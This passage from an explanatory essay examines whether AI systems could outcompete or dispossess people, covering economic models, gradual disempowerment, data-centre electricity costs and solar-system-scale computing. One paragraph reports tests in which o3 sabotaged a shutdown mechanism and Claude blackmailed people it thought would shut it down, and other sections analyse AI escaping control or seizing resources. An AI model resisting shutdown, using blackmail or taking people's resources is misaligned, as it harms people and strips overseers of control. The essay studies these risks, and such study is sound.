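Ownership does not help people in this model. They own all the firms and all the electricity, but the price of electricity falls to zero because nobody can use it to make anything people want. In Korinek's model, people who kept the land could at least live on its rent.

Ely and Szentes leave out several ways people could respond. In their model, people can't modify the software, start again from a clean copy, or run a factory without AI, even though such a factory would be very profitable if electricity were free. No government notices that the supply of goods is falling. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about the model, suggests that rising costs could slow the machines' reproduction and that people could make more elaborate contracts with them. Copying errors are unlikely in ordinary software, which computers can copy exactly.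 They are more plausible when one AI helps to train the next, because the new system is never quite the same as the old one.

The model assumes that firms can always unplug a machine, which may be too favorable to people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes tests in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down.

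Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) accepts that evolving AIs could be very dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision, but doubts this will happen soon. Supervision does matter, as it does with cows, which have come to suit farmers because farmers choose which ones breed. But the machines in Ely and Szentes's model escape control even under supervision, because their breeders can't see small differences between them.

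### Institutions that no longer need people

Machines might also come to use resources for themselves because the people who own them stop making the decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose their influence over society without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile machine. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI fills these roles, institutions have less to lose by neglecting people.

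Suppose a pension fund owns shares in a robot company, and software manages both. The company outgrows its rivals by reinvesting all its profits. The pensioners are rich on paper, but the shares pay no dividends. The pensioners can spend their wealth only by selling shares, and every year more of the buyers are funds run the same way. They could vote for a dividend, but the software that advises them recommends against it. Eventually the company uses all its output to build more robots, although no one has broken the law or taken anything from the pensioners.

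*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. This is a strong assumption, because chip factories still need skilled staff and peaceful trade. Millions of people losing their incomes could also strike, riot or vote to stop the process before machines could operate without them.

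Institutions may also look after people they don't need. Qatar's government depends very little on its citizens' work or taxes and treats them generously. Other governments with large oil revenues have left most of their people poor, so a machine economy might provide for people or leave them poor.

### What if machines could simply take things?

A tax or a reservation works only if machines obey the law. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge this and warn that people might be no more able to enforce their property rights against a far more intelligent AI than a two-year-old is against adults.

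In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) models a world without property rights using Piccione and Rubinstein's "jungle economy", in which nobody trades and stronger agents take whatever they want from weaker ones. The AI's only goal is to make paperclips, a standard example of an aim that sounds harmless. If the AI is stronger than every person, it takes everything, unless it reaches a point where more resources are no use to it and leaves the rest.

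A new AI has no strength and must spend resources to gain some. Suppose ten people, ranked from weakest to strongest, own 10 units each. If the AI must spend 4 units to become strong enough to rob each person, it gains 6 units from every robbery and ends up taking everything. If it must spend 2 units for the first robbery, 4 for the second, 6 for the third and so on, it robs the four weakest people and stops, because the fifth robbery would use as much as it brought in. In both cases, the AI robs the weakest first and uses their property to attack the next person. It also needs some resources to start with, which it might get by trading or by persuading people to help it.

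Gans then argues that the AI might choose to stay weak. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. To become stronger, the paperclip AI would have to switch on one designed to gather power. This second AI would soon become the stronger of the two and take the resources meant for paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore faces the same control problem as the people who built it, and solves the problem by leaving the power-gathering AI switched off. It can safely use a research AI, since it can withhold resources from that AI. Without power, the paperclip AI has to trade for anything else it needs.

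Gans acknowledges that the argument fails if an AI can grow stronger while keeping its original goal. It might do this by making exact copies of itself, which would also want paperclips. Also, knowing about a danger does not always prevent it. AI companies know that they may lose control of more powerful systems and build them anyway, partly because they expect their rivals to do so. A paperclip AI with rivals would face the same pressure.

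Gans adds that an AI that gets everything by voluntary trade can't make people worse off. This may be true of the people it trades with, but a tenant is still worse off if her landlord willingly sells the building to the AI.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models what an AI would do with a place it doesn't care about. The model divides the world into regions, and the AI can act in each of them and use resources from one in another. The AI places no value on what happens in one region, where people might live. If it can take more resources from that region than it spends taking them, and can use the surplus to pursue its goals elsewhere, then leaving the region alone is never its best plan.

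Suppose an AI cares only about building telescopes on the Moon, and Earth holds 100 units of metal that it could use. If mining and shipping the metal uses 30 units, the AI gains 70 by stripping Earth, whether or not it bears people any ill will. It will stay away if people can defend themselves well enough that taking the metal would use more than 100 units, or if they can offer a trade worth more than 70.

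### Would machines leave Earth its sunlight?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that superintelligent machines would not leave Earth alone just because it is a small part of the solar system. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Benson-Tilsen and Soares did their work. He imagines the machines surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, which is less than one part in two billion. Yudkowsky argues that they wouldn't do this merely because the loss is small, just as the French billionaire Bernard Arnault wouldn't give a stranger $77.18, the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune, merely because he can afford it.

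People would struggle to buy the sunlight instead. The sunlight reaching Earth comes to nearly 22 megawatts per person, enough to run more than 200,000 100-watt machines. To outbid other users for that share, each person would have to offer the machines something worth more than the work of all 200,000.

Others reply that such a low cost is a reason for hope, because a machine that cared about people even slightly, or wanted to keep Earth as a kind of museum, could spare it. Doing so would barely put the machine at a disadvantage against its competitors. At 45 percent annual growth, a machine that gave up one part in two billion of its income would take more than four billion years to fall to half the size of a rival that gave up nothing.

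Arnault's behaviour fits both views. He doesn't send money to every stranger, but his family and his company pledged €200 million in 2019 to rebuild Notre-Dame, a far larger share of his fortune than $77. Yudkowsky's claim is about machines that don't care about people, and a commenter in the forum discussion *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* agrees with it on that condition. But the claim doesn't establish whether machines would care. If they did, even a little, it would matter a great deal how little they would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight.

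Machines might also want metal. Earth has about 0.2 percent of the mass of the planets, a share roughly five million times as large as its share of the Sun's light, and about half the mass of the four rocky planets. Machines that needed metal would therefore give up much more by leaving Earth alone than machines that needed only sunlight, and they would probably use Earth's metal first because they would start there.

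### Living under the same law

Hanson relies more on machines' need for law than on their kindness. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, he argued that people and robots need a shared law that keeps the peace more than they need shared values. Machines with different goals will need a way to settle disputes and trade safely. If people own property under the same legal system, taking it could worry any machine that might later be the weaker side in a dispute.

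Law already protects people who can't defend themselves. The two-year-old in Korinek and Stiglitz's comparison can't stop an adult from taking her toys, but she can inherit a house, and a court can stop her uncle from selling it and keeping the money. Pensioners keep their savings even though younger people could overpower them.

However, adults care about children, and most expect to become pensioners themselves. Machines would have neither reason to protect people. They could also agree to take property only from humans, so that no machine would need to fear being next. Colonial governments often protected settlers' land from other settlers while taking land from the people who already lived there. Carvalho considers the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent for the future he fears.

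People would be harder to single out if their property were mixed with that of machines. A court that cancelled people's shares in a company would make the shares that machines owned in it less secure. Korinek and Stiglitz's reservation, a ban on selling land to machines, would keep people from losing their land in the market, but it would also create a separate category of human property, which machines could abolish without endangering their own.

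## Are data centres already taking resources from households?

The companies that own data centres buy electricity, memory chips and grid connections, all of which households also depend on. No machine has yet outbid a person for farmland. Data centres use less than 2 percent of the world's electricity, but they have raised household bills in parts of the eastern United States, mostly because of forecasts of their future demand.

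### How much electricity do they use?

The most widely used totals for data centres' electricity consumption come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Its *Energy demand from AI* put the 2024 total at about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh). One terawatt-hour powers roughly 95,000 American homes for a year. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, consumption grew by 17 percent in 2025, to 485 TWh, and consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent.

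| Year | Data centres (TWh) | World (TWh) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 | about 28,000 | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 485 | 28,200 | 1.7% |
| 2030, projected | 950 to 1,000 | 33,600 | about 3% |

The world totals for 2025 and 2030 are IEA figures reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. One IEA web page puts data centres' share at 1.5 percent in 2025 as well, slightly less than the agency's totals imply. The higher projection for 2030 is newer and comes from the IEA's November 2026 outlook, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

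All these numbers are estimates, because few companies publish what their data centres consume. The IEA bases its estimates mainly on the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year. For the November outlook, it also used satellite images to track the construction of 93 large AI sites, according to the Turkish news report *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* (TRT Haber).

Data centres are projected to account for a little under a tenth of the growth in world electricity use between 2025 and 2030, with the rest coming from industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning and other uses. By this measure, data centres are far from crowding people out.

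Efficiency gains have not held down data centres' total energy use. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take under 4 TWh a year. But people have moved on to video generation and to agents that carry out long tasks, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple query.

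Demand is also concentrated geographically, which a world average doesn't show. A large AI data centre can draw more than 100 megawatts, as much as 100,000 households, and the biggest one under construction could draw as much as 2 million households. Electricity is expensive to send long distances, so a region that gets several of these centres in a few years has to find the power locally.

### The capacity auctions

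PJM runs the largest grid in the United States, serving 67 million people in thirteen states and Washington, D.C. Its territory includes Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year, normally three years ahead. Customers pay for this *capacity* on top of the electricity they use.

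The price of capacity rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. The next three auctions all reached their price caps, which were between $325 and about $333, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

A small rise in demand can cause a jump like this because every power station receives the same price, set by the most expensive one needed. Suppose a region needs 100 power stations, and the most expensive requires $50 a day to stand ready. All of them get $50, so the bill is $5,000. Data centres then add enough demand for five more stations, the most expensive of which needs $100. All 105 get $100, and the bill is $10,500. A 5 percent rise in demand has more than doubled the bill. Even if the data centres pay the $500 for the five extra stations, everyone else's bill doubles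 to $10,000, although they are using no more electricity than before.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, has estimated the effect by comparing auction results with and without data-centre demand. In its annual report, it calculated that data centres added $6.5 billion, or 65.5 percent, to the cost of the 2027/28 auction (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). Utility Dive reported in July 2026 that the monitor attributes $29.4 billion of capacity charges over the latest four auctions to data centres, or 46 percent of the total.

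About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion came from forecasts of data centres that did not yet exist at the time of the auctions, Utility Dive reported. If developers cancel some of these projects, customers will have paid to reserve power stations for data centres that never opened.

The estimates have weaknesses. They compare the real auction with one without data centres, but in that case some old power stations might have closed, which would have pushed the price up anyway. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, has also been campaigning for data centres to have a separate auction, so he isn't neutral in the policy dispute. And the $16.4 billion total for the July 2026 auction is not what customers will pay, because many suppliers own power stations or have long-term contracts that shield them from the auction price (PJM, 2026).

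However, the price cap hides some of the upward pressure on prices. In PJM's simulation, the July price without the cap would have been $554.72 and the total $29.7 billion, according to Phillips's newsletter article *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*.

Capacity is also only one part of the cost of power. Howland (2026) reported in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that PJM's total wholesale costs had risen 46 percent to $56.7 billion by the time of the monitor's August 2026 report, and that data-centre load made up 9 percent of them. That share is about $5 billion, which would explain less than a third of the rise even if all of it were new.

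*Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*, from The Energy News Beat, reports that New Jersey's utility board said in June 2025 that capacity prices were the main cause of increases of $22.67 to $28.02 in monthly household bills. The effect was expected to be much smaller in Maryland, where the state's consumer advocate estimated that customers of the utility Pepco would pay $2.50 a month more in 2026/27, while customers of another utility would pay $3.36 less after credits.

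### How can more demand make electricity cheaper?

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, compared electricity prices across the country's states between 2019 and 2024. After adjusting for inflation, prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest and generally rose where demand shrank, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association. In *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), the laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, add that having many data centres in a state doesn't seem to change this pattern.

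The likely reason is that much of an electricity bill pays for poles, wires and substations, which cost about the same however much power flows through them. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to maintain and its customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours. They must then pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover that cost. If a new data centre uses another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and pays the same rate as everyone else, the charge falls to about 8.3 cents for all customers.

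This works only while the grid has spare capacity. If the data centre needs a new power station and transmission line, and the utility spreads their cost over everyone, the charge can rise above 10 cents. So the national study and the PJM estimates can both be right. For most of 2019 to 2024, American utilities had spare capacity and could add supply cheaply, but PJM has run short. In the July 2026 auction it bought 6,831 megawatts less than it needs for its reliability standard, and Power Magazine reported that only 525 megawatts of what it bought were new or upgraded. New Jersey's investigation found that investors were reluctant to build, partly because they couldn't tell how many data centres would actually be built. The laboratory and Brattle treat PJM as an exception and warn that the past may be a poor guide to the future.

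The state comparison has other limitations. Data centre developers look for cheap power, so low prices may have attracted the demand rather than resulted from it. A state's average price can also fall without any household paying less. If homes pay 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a new data centre pays 8 cents, the average falls when the data centre opens, even though every home still pays 15 cents.

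National figures don't suggest a crisis yet. Preliminary data in *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* show that average retail electricity prices in 2025, adjusted for inflation, were 3 percent higher than in 2019 and 6 percent lower than in 2010. The Kleinman Center's *Is a New Era of Electricity Prices Beginning?* notes that prices rose faster than inflation in 2025 after years of roughly tracking it, but one year is too short to establish a trend.

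### Splitting the bill

Households in PJM still get their electricity, but they also pay part of the cost of supplying data centres, because the grid operator buys capacity for everyone at once and divides the cost. This differs from being outbid in an ordinary auction, where a household that loses to a richer buyer goes without but keeps its money.

The remedy is to change how the bill is split, which regulators are arguing about. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Bowring says they can't keep the pledge under PJM's present rules. He wants data centres to contract for their own power stations, or to buy capacity in a separate auction with 15-year contracts.

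PJM planned a one-time purchase of the missing 6,831 megawatts at an average price of up to $555 per megawatt per day, which would cost at most about $1.4 billion a year. Its first plan would have spread the cost over all customers in each zone. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees PJM, accepted the plan in September 2026 but suspended it for five months, largely because of doubts about who would pay. PJM then proposed to divide the cost according to the growth in large loads. In October the commission approved a register of large electricity users but rejected rules that would have let some data centres connect without bringing new capacity if they agreed to cut their use before an emergency. It ruled that these rules would intrude on the states' powers and appeared to discriminate against large users, as reported in T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers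 ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

In late November, consumer advocates from five states asked the commission to postpone PJM's auction, which was due to open on 9 December. The monitor had warned that the auction could add another $5 billion to $10 billion in costs. PJM's board refused to delay it, arguing that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable and that the price cap would keep prices from rising further, according to Phillips in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*.

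### Memory chips and places on the grid

Computer memory is a clearer case of outbidding. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it, and they also make most of the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon wafer as the same amount of ordinary memory. If a factory that could make 90 units of ordinary memory switches a third of its wafers to high-bandwidth memory, it makes 10 units for AI and 60 for everyone else, 30 fewer than before.

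In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers can build more factories, so memory isn't a fixed factor and its price should eventually come down. Until then, a person buying a laptop is competing with data centres for memory made from the same wafers. Unlike heating, though, a laptop is a purchase most people can delay.

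Developers mostly wait in a queue for grid connections. The data centres planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can currently support, according to the IEA's November outlook. Texas paused approvals in August 2026. The IEA doesn't expect companies to build everything they have planned, but doubtful projects can delay sound ones behind them in the queue.

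A shortage of grid capacity can also delay new homes. In 2022, the Greater London Authority warned housebuilders in three west London boroughs that large new developments might have to wait years for electricity, in some cases until 2035, because data centres had reserved much of the local capacity. Existing residents kept their supply, but the shortage affected people who would have moved into the new homes, some of whom would never have known why there were so few flats to rent.

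Data centre developers in the United States are trying to avoid the queue for grid connections by building their own gas power stations. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, and manufacturers can't keep up. A utility that wants a turbine for a town's power station now has to compete with these developers for it.

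### What do machines consume?

Korinek has tried to measure how much of the economy people and machines each take for their own upkeep and growth, which he calls their *absorption*. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, divided up American spending in the second quarter of 2018. He counted consumption, which was 68 percent of GDP, as human absorption. He counted investment, at 18 percent, as machine absorption and treated the 17 percent spent by government as shared. (The total exceeds 100 percent because Americans also buy imports, which GDP leaves out.)

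In the American national accounts for 2024, consumption was about $19.8 trillion, investment $5.3 trillion and government spending $5.0 trillion, in an economy of roughly $29 trillion. To the nearest percentage point, the shares are again 68, 18 and 17. Korinek told the Darden School of Business that the machine economy had been growing at double-digit rates while the human economy almost stagnated. But by his own broad categories, the two have grown at about the same pace since 2018.

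But investment is a poor measure of what machines consume, because about a fifth of it is housing for people and it leaves out most of what keeps computers running. When someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot and the provider spends $4 of that on electricity, the national accounts record $20 of household consumption. The electricity is an intermediate input, so it isn't counted as investment. Korinek notes this problem and says his figures severely understate machine absorption.

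Spending on data centres alone is a better measure of the change. Technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018, according to the Darden article, and worldwide investment in data centres reached $565 billion in 2025. The two figures cover slightly different things, but differences in definition can't explain a gap that large. Even so, $565 billion is only about half a percent of world output.

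Even a perfect count of where resources go wouldn't show who benefits. The machine agents in Korinek's Malthusian race could do without human customers, but present data centres can't. The IEA points out that data centres have become too expensive for technology companies to fund themselves, so construction depends on investors who expect a return. If people stopped paying for AI, the owners would stop buying chips and eventually switch the servers off.

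The conflict over electricity in PJM is therefore between people who use AI or own shares in the companies that sell it and people who pay higher bills. Many people are in both groups. Someone in New Jersey may pay $25 more for power but also use a chatbot at work and have a pension fund that owns Microsoft shares, while her neighbour may pay the higher bill without either benefit.

Some of this resembles the early stage of the race that Korinek and Stiglitz described, but an ordinary investment boom would look much the same. In the 1840s, for example, railway builders drove up the price of iron, which later fell.

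### Moving computers off Earth

If data centres could run on sunlight in space, they would not need farmland or have to wait for a grid connection. A satellite that orbits along the line between day and night is almost always in sunlight. Google estimates that a solar panel there can produce up to eight times as much energy in a year as the same panel on the ground.

In November 2025, Google announced Suncatcher, a research project on clusters of satellites that carry its AI chips and exchange data by laser. In the example its engineers worked out, 81 satellites fly within a kilometre of the cluster's centre, because the lasers can carry enough data only over short distances. The engineers also tested a chip in a proton beam to imitate radiation in orbit. Its memory was the most sensitive part, but began to show irregularities only at nearly three times the dose expected over five years.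 Google planned to launch two prototype satellites with the company Planet by early 2027.

The economics depend on the cost of launches. Google's engineers calculated that at a launch price of $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite would cost roughly $800 a year for each kilowatt of power it supplied. American data centres pay between $600 and $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity. This comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites. The engineers thought launch prices might fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, but at the time launches cost more than ten times that.

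In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. It also asked to be excused from the usual launch deadlines, so the filing is better evidence of ambition than of a schedule. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of computing annually, nearly as much as the 120 gigawatts of all existing data centres. At 100 tonnes per rocket, this would take 10,000 launches a year, or one every 53 minutes.

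The only hardware in orbit so far has been tiny by comparison. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and ran AI models on it.

Data centres in space could be kept cool, though the equipment would make them heavier and more expensive. Engineers often object that the computers would overheat, because there is no air or water to carry heat away and a satellite has to radiate it. A flat panel at 20°C that radiates from both sides sheds about 750 watts per square metre, so a 100-megawatt data centre would need some 130,000 square metres of radiator, or about 19 football pitches. The solar panels to power it would need more than twice that area.

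Repairs may be a bigger problem. On Earth, a technician can replace a failed chip in minutes, and an owner can install better chips in the same building every few years. In orbit, a fault can mean losing the whole satellite, and installing better chips requires another launch. A million satellites would be about seventy times as many as were operating when SpaceX filed its request. That many would make collisions more likely and spoil many astronomers' observations.

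Plans for the Moon are less developed. Lonestar, an American company, sent a small data store there in 2025 on a commercial lander, which tipped over on arrival. Most of the Moon has two weeks of darkness at a time, so a solar-powered computer would need enormous batteries or a site near one of the poles. Signals take more than two and a half seconds to go there and back, which is acceptable for storing backups but slow for a conversation. Musk has also suggested building satellites in lunar factories, which do not yet exist, and launching them with an electromagnetic catapult to avoid lifting them out of Earth's much stronger gravity.

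Orbital data centres would reduce competition with households for electricity and grid connections, but not for memory chips, because they would need the same chips as data centres on the ground.

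## If people were priced out, where in the solar system could they live?

Where people could live would depend on how much of the Sun's energy machines were using by then. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, roughly 0.01 percent of the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach Earth. The Sun's whole output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, more than two billion times what Earth receives.

Energy use would have to double thirteen times to match the sunlight reaching Earth, and another thirty-one times to match the Sun's output. All forty-four doublings would take about 1,500 years at 2 percent growth a year, or 66 years if energy use doubled every eighteen months. Korinek and Stiglitz think that very capable machines might remove one resource limit after another, and mention energy from beyond Earth as a way past the limit on sunlight.

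### Earth would get too hot first

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. Averaged over the Earth's surface, this heat now comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre (Balbi and Lingam, 2024, *Waste Heat and Habitability*). Greenhouse gases from human activity trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat is a negligible part of global warming today.

It would not stay negligible if energy use kept doubling. The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, and a warmer surface radiates more, so extra heat raises the temperature until the two balance. Balbi and Lingam's formula for the rise is:

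ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^¼ − 1

T₀ is the present average temperature, 288 kelvin (15°C), and ΔT is the rise. Q is waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight at Earth (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the share of sunlight Earth reflects, about 0.3.

Balbi and Lingam assume that a rapid rise of 6 degrees would be enough to cause a global collapse in biodiversity, and that with a rise of 42 degrees the planet could start to lose its oceans. By the formula, a 6-degree rise takes about 20 watts per square metre, or 500 times the present amount. That is nine doublings. The oceans would be at risk after twelve, and energy use would match the sunlight the Earth receives after thirteen. Balbi and Lingam find that, at 1 percent growth a year, a planet like Earth becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth. With a doubling every eighteen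 months, the 6-degree rise would come in less than fourteen years from now.

Fusion power and power beamed down from satellites add their full amount of heat to the Earth. Solar panels on the ground add less, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. They add only the heat from light that the ground would have reflected. Even so, covering the whole Earth in perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 degrees.

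Computers can work at temperatures that would kill crops, so their owners might tolerate a much hotter Earth than people could. Farmers who refused to sell their land could still lose it to the heat. A limit or tax on waste heat would protect them, and would also give the owners of computers a reason to move them into space, where they could radiate heat without warming the Earth.

### How much computing could the Sun power?

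In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature at which the computer releases heat, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts for 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation takes about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Each operation erases many bits, so the chip's energy use is closer to Landauer's limit than that, but still far above it.

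A computer could in principle avoid the limit by never erasing anything. It would have to clear its memory by running its calculations backwards, which takes extra time and circuitry, and it would still have to erase random errors.

Because the minimum energy is proportional to temperature, a joule can do more computing in a colder machine. Robert Bradbury, an American writer on technology, designed a star-sized computer that would reuse the same energy at lower and lower temperatures. In a mailing-list post, *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (Bradbury, 1999), he named it the Matrioshka brain, after the Russian dolls that fit inside one another. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) also allows for versions built away from a star if they have another large source of power.

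The innermost shell of a Matrioshka brain absorbs sunlight, computes with it and radiates the waste heat outwards. The next shell is cooler, so it can run on that heat, much as a steam engine runs on the difference between a hot boiler and cool air. It then radiates heat to a third, still cooler shell. Bradbury (1999), in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, puts each shell as close to the star as it can go without melting, to keep signal paths short. Shells near the star would use heat-resistant materials such as titanium carbide, and shells far from it would use superconductors. The outermost shell would be almost as cold as empty space.

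The temperatures of the five shells in this table come from an example in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023). Each shell's distance from the Sun is the radius it needs to radiate the Sun's whole output at its temperature.

| Temperature of shell | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Useful work, as a share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
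| 1,000 K | 0.15 | 83% |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 70% |
| 100 K | 15 | 67% |
| 30 K | 170 | 70% |
| 10 K | 1,500 | 67% |

The shares add up to more than 350 percent because computing doesn't destroy energy. Each shell passes on all the energy it receives, but at a lower temperature. Saturn, at 9.6 on this scale, lies between the second and third shells, so anyone living there would be inside the machine.

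Wright, an astronomer at Penn State, shows that the extra shells are useless to computers that have reached Landauer's limit. The Sun's surface is at roughly 6,000 kelvin, and the number of bits that a shell at temperature T can erase is proportional to 6,000/T − 1. One shell at 300 kelvin gives 20 − 1 = 19. Adding a shell at 1,000 kelvin inside it gives 6 − 1 = 5 for the inner shell and leaves 20 − 6 = 14 for the outer one. The total is still 19, but two shells have to be built instead of one. Nesting helps only if computers use far more energy than the limit requires, as present ones do, because then the amount of computing depends on how much work the shells extract and not on how cold they are.

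Bigger, colder shells also add little computing for the matter they use. Doubling a shell's mass raises its computing by only about 20 percent. Wright finds that machines without enough matter to surround the Sun should put what they have as close to it as their equipment can stand. This would help people who hope to live further out, at least while matter is scarce.

Heat also limits how much matter machines could usefully turn into computers. Bradbury quotes an estimate from the engineer Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* that tightly packed mechanical logic would produce about 10¹² watts per cubic metre, more than any cooling system could remove. Twenty cubic metres would use as much power as all of humanity. The Sun's entire output could power only a cube of it 72 kilometres on each side, with a few millionths of Mercury's mass. Bradbury points out that the radiators and cooling fluid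 would weigh much more than the computers. Still, machines that live on sunlight would run short of energy long before they had turned all the planets into processors, as the machines in *Accelerando* set out to do. They might use the rest of the matter for memory, which can sit idle without using power, or as fuel for fusion.

### Taking Mercury apart

Machines would need some planetary matter to build the collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe how to get it from Mercury, which is near the Sun and rich in metal. Their real subject is whether a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies, and they use a Dyson swarm as the power source. They make five assumptions:

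- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as usable energy.
- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A tenth of the available energy goes into throwing material off the planet.
- Turning that material into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of Mercury is suitable for making collectors.

The new collectors send power back to Mercury, which lets the machines there launch more material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules. On these figures, a square metre of collector can power the launch of enough metal for nearly 700 more square metres in five years, so a few rounds are enough to go from one square kilometre to a swarm that surrounds the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet removed in the last four years.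 The exact numbers matter little because growth is so fast. If each round took fifty years instead of five, the job would still take only a few centuries.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog article, finds that heat is a problem for the timetable. By the end, a large part of the Sun's output would be going to Mercury. If all of it turned to heat there, the planet would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000. If the launch equipment could work at 2,000 kelvin and turned half of the energy it received into lifting, supplying enough energy to take the whole planet apart would take about 850 years. At 4,000 kelvin, it would take about 50. With the efficiency of one tenth that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, it could take up to nine times as long.

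Machines could avoid most of this delay by using less metal. The original plan provides enough metal for mirrors half a millimetre thick, but Armstrong and Sandberg expect the actual mirrors to be mostly film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. If the supports added little weight, the swarm would need about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, and heat would delay the project by only a few years. Asteroids could also supply that much metal. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post whose author rebuilt the model, describes dismantling Mercury as unlikely and examines asteroids and orbits closer to the Sun instead.

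So a swarm could take most of the Sun's light while leaving every planet in place. People on Earth would still freeze if the swarm left no gap for sunlight to reach them.

### Is sunlight cheaper further from the Sun?

In a city, people who can't afford the centre move further out, where land is cheaper. Similarly, people might be able to move away from the Sun to places where machines bid little. But sunlight gets weaker with distance, so the cheaper places also provide less energy.

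Suppose a machine will pay up to $1 a year for one watt of continuous power, and a square metre of collector costs $20 a year to build and maintain anywhere in the solar system. Collectors turn 20 percent of the sunlight that hits them into electricity. A person needs 10 kilowatts, about what the average American now uses for all purposes. The prices in this example are invented, but the sunlight figures are real.

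| Place | Sunlight (W/m²) | Collector for 10 kW | Highest rent a machine would pay per m² | Cost of 10 kW to a person, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's orbit | 9,100 | 5.5 m² | about $1,800 | $10,000 |
| Earth's orbit | 1,360 | 37 m² | $252 | $10,000 |
| Mars's orbit | 590 | 85 m² | $97 | $10,000 |
| Jupiter's orbit | 50 | 1,000 m² | nothing | $20,000 |
| Saturn's orbit | 15 | 3,400 m² | nothing | $68,000 |

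Space for a solar collector at Saturn would be free, because each square metre of collector would cost $20 and produce only $3 worth of power. But a person needs 3,400 square metres there, so her energy would cost almost seven times as much as near Earth. If she couldn't afford the price machines pay for energy near Earth, she couldn't afford to live at Saturn either. Ricardo described the same thing in farming, where the worst land in use earns no rent because it barely repays the work of farming it.

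People could still make a living on land like that if their time were worth nothing elsewhere. A family on a poor hillside may grow enough to eat even though no company would pay anyone to farm there. Similarly, people whose work had no market value might build their own collectors at Saturn for much less than $20 a year each. But a hill farmer gets air, rain and soil for free, while settlers at Saturn would have to make all three and would need a lot of machinery before they could start.

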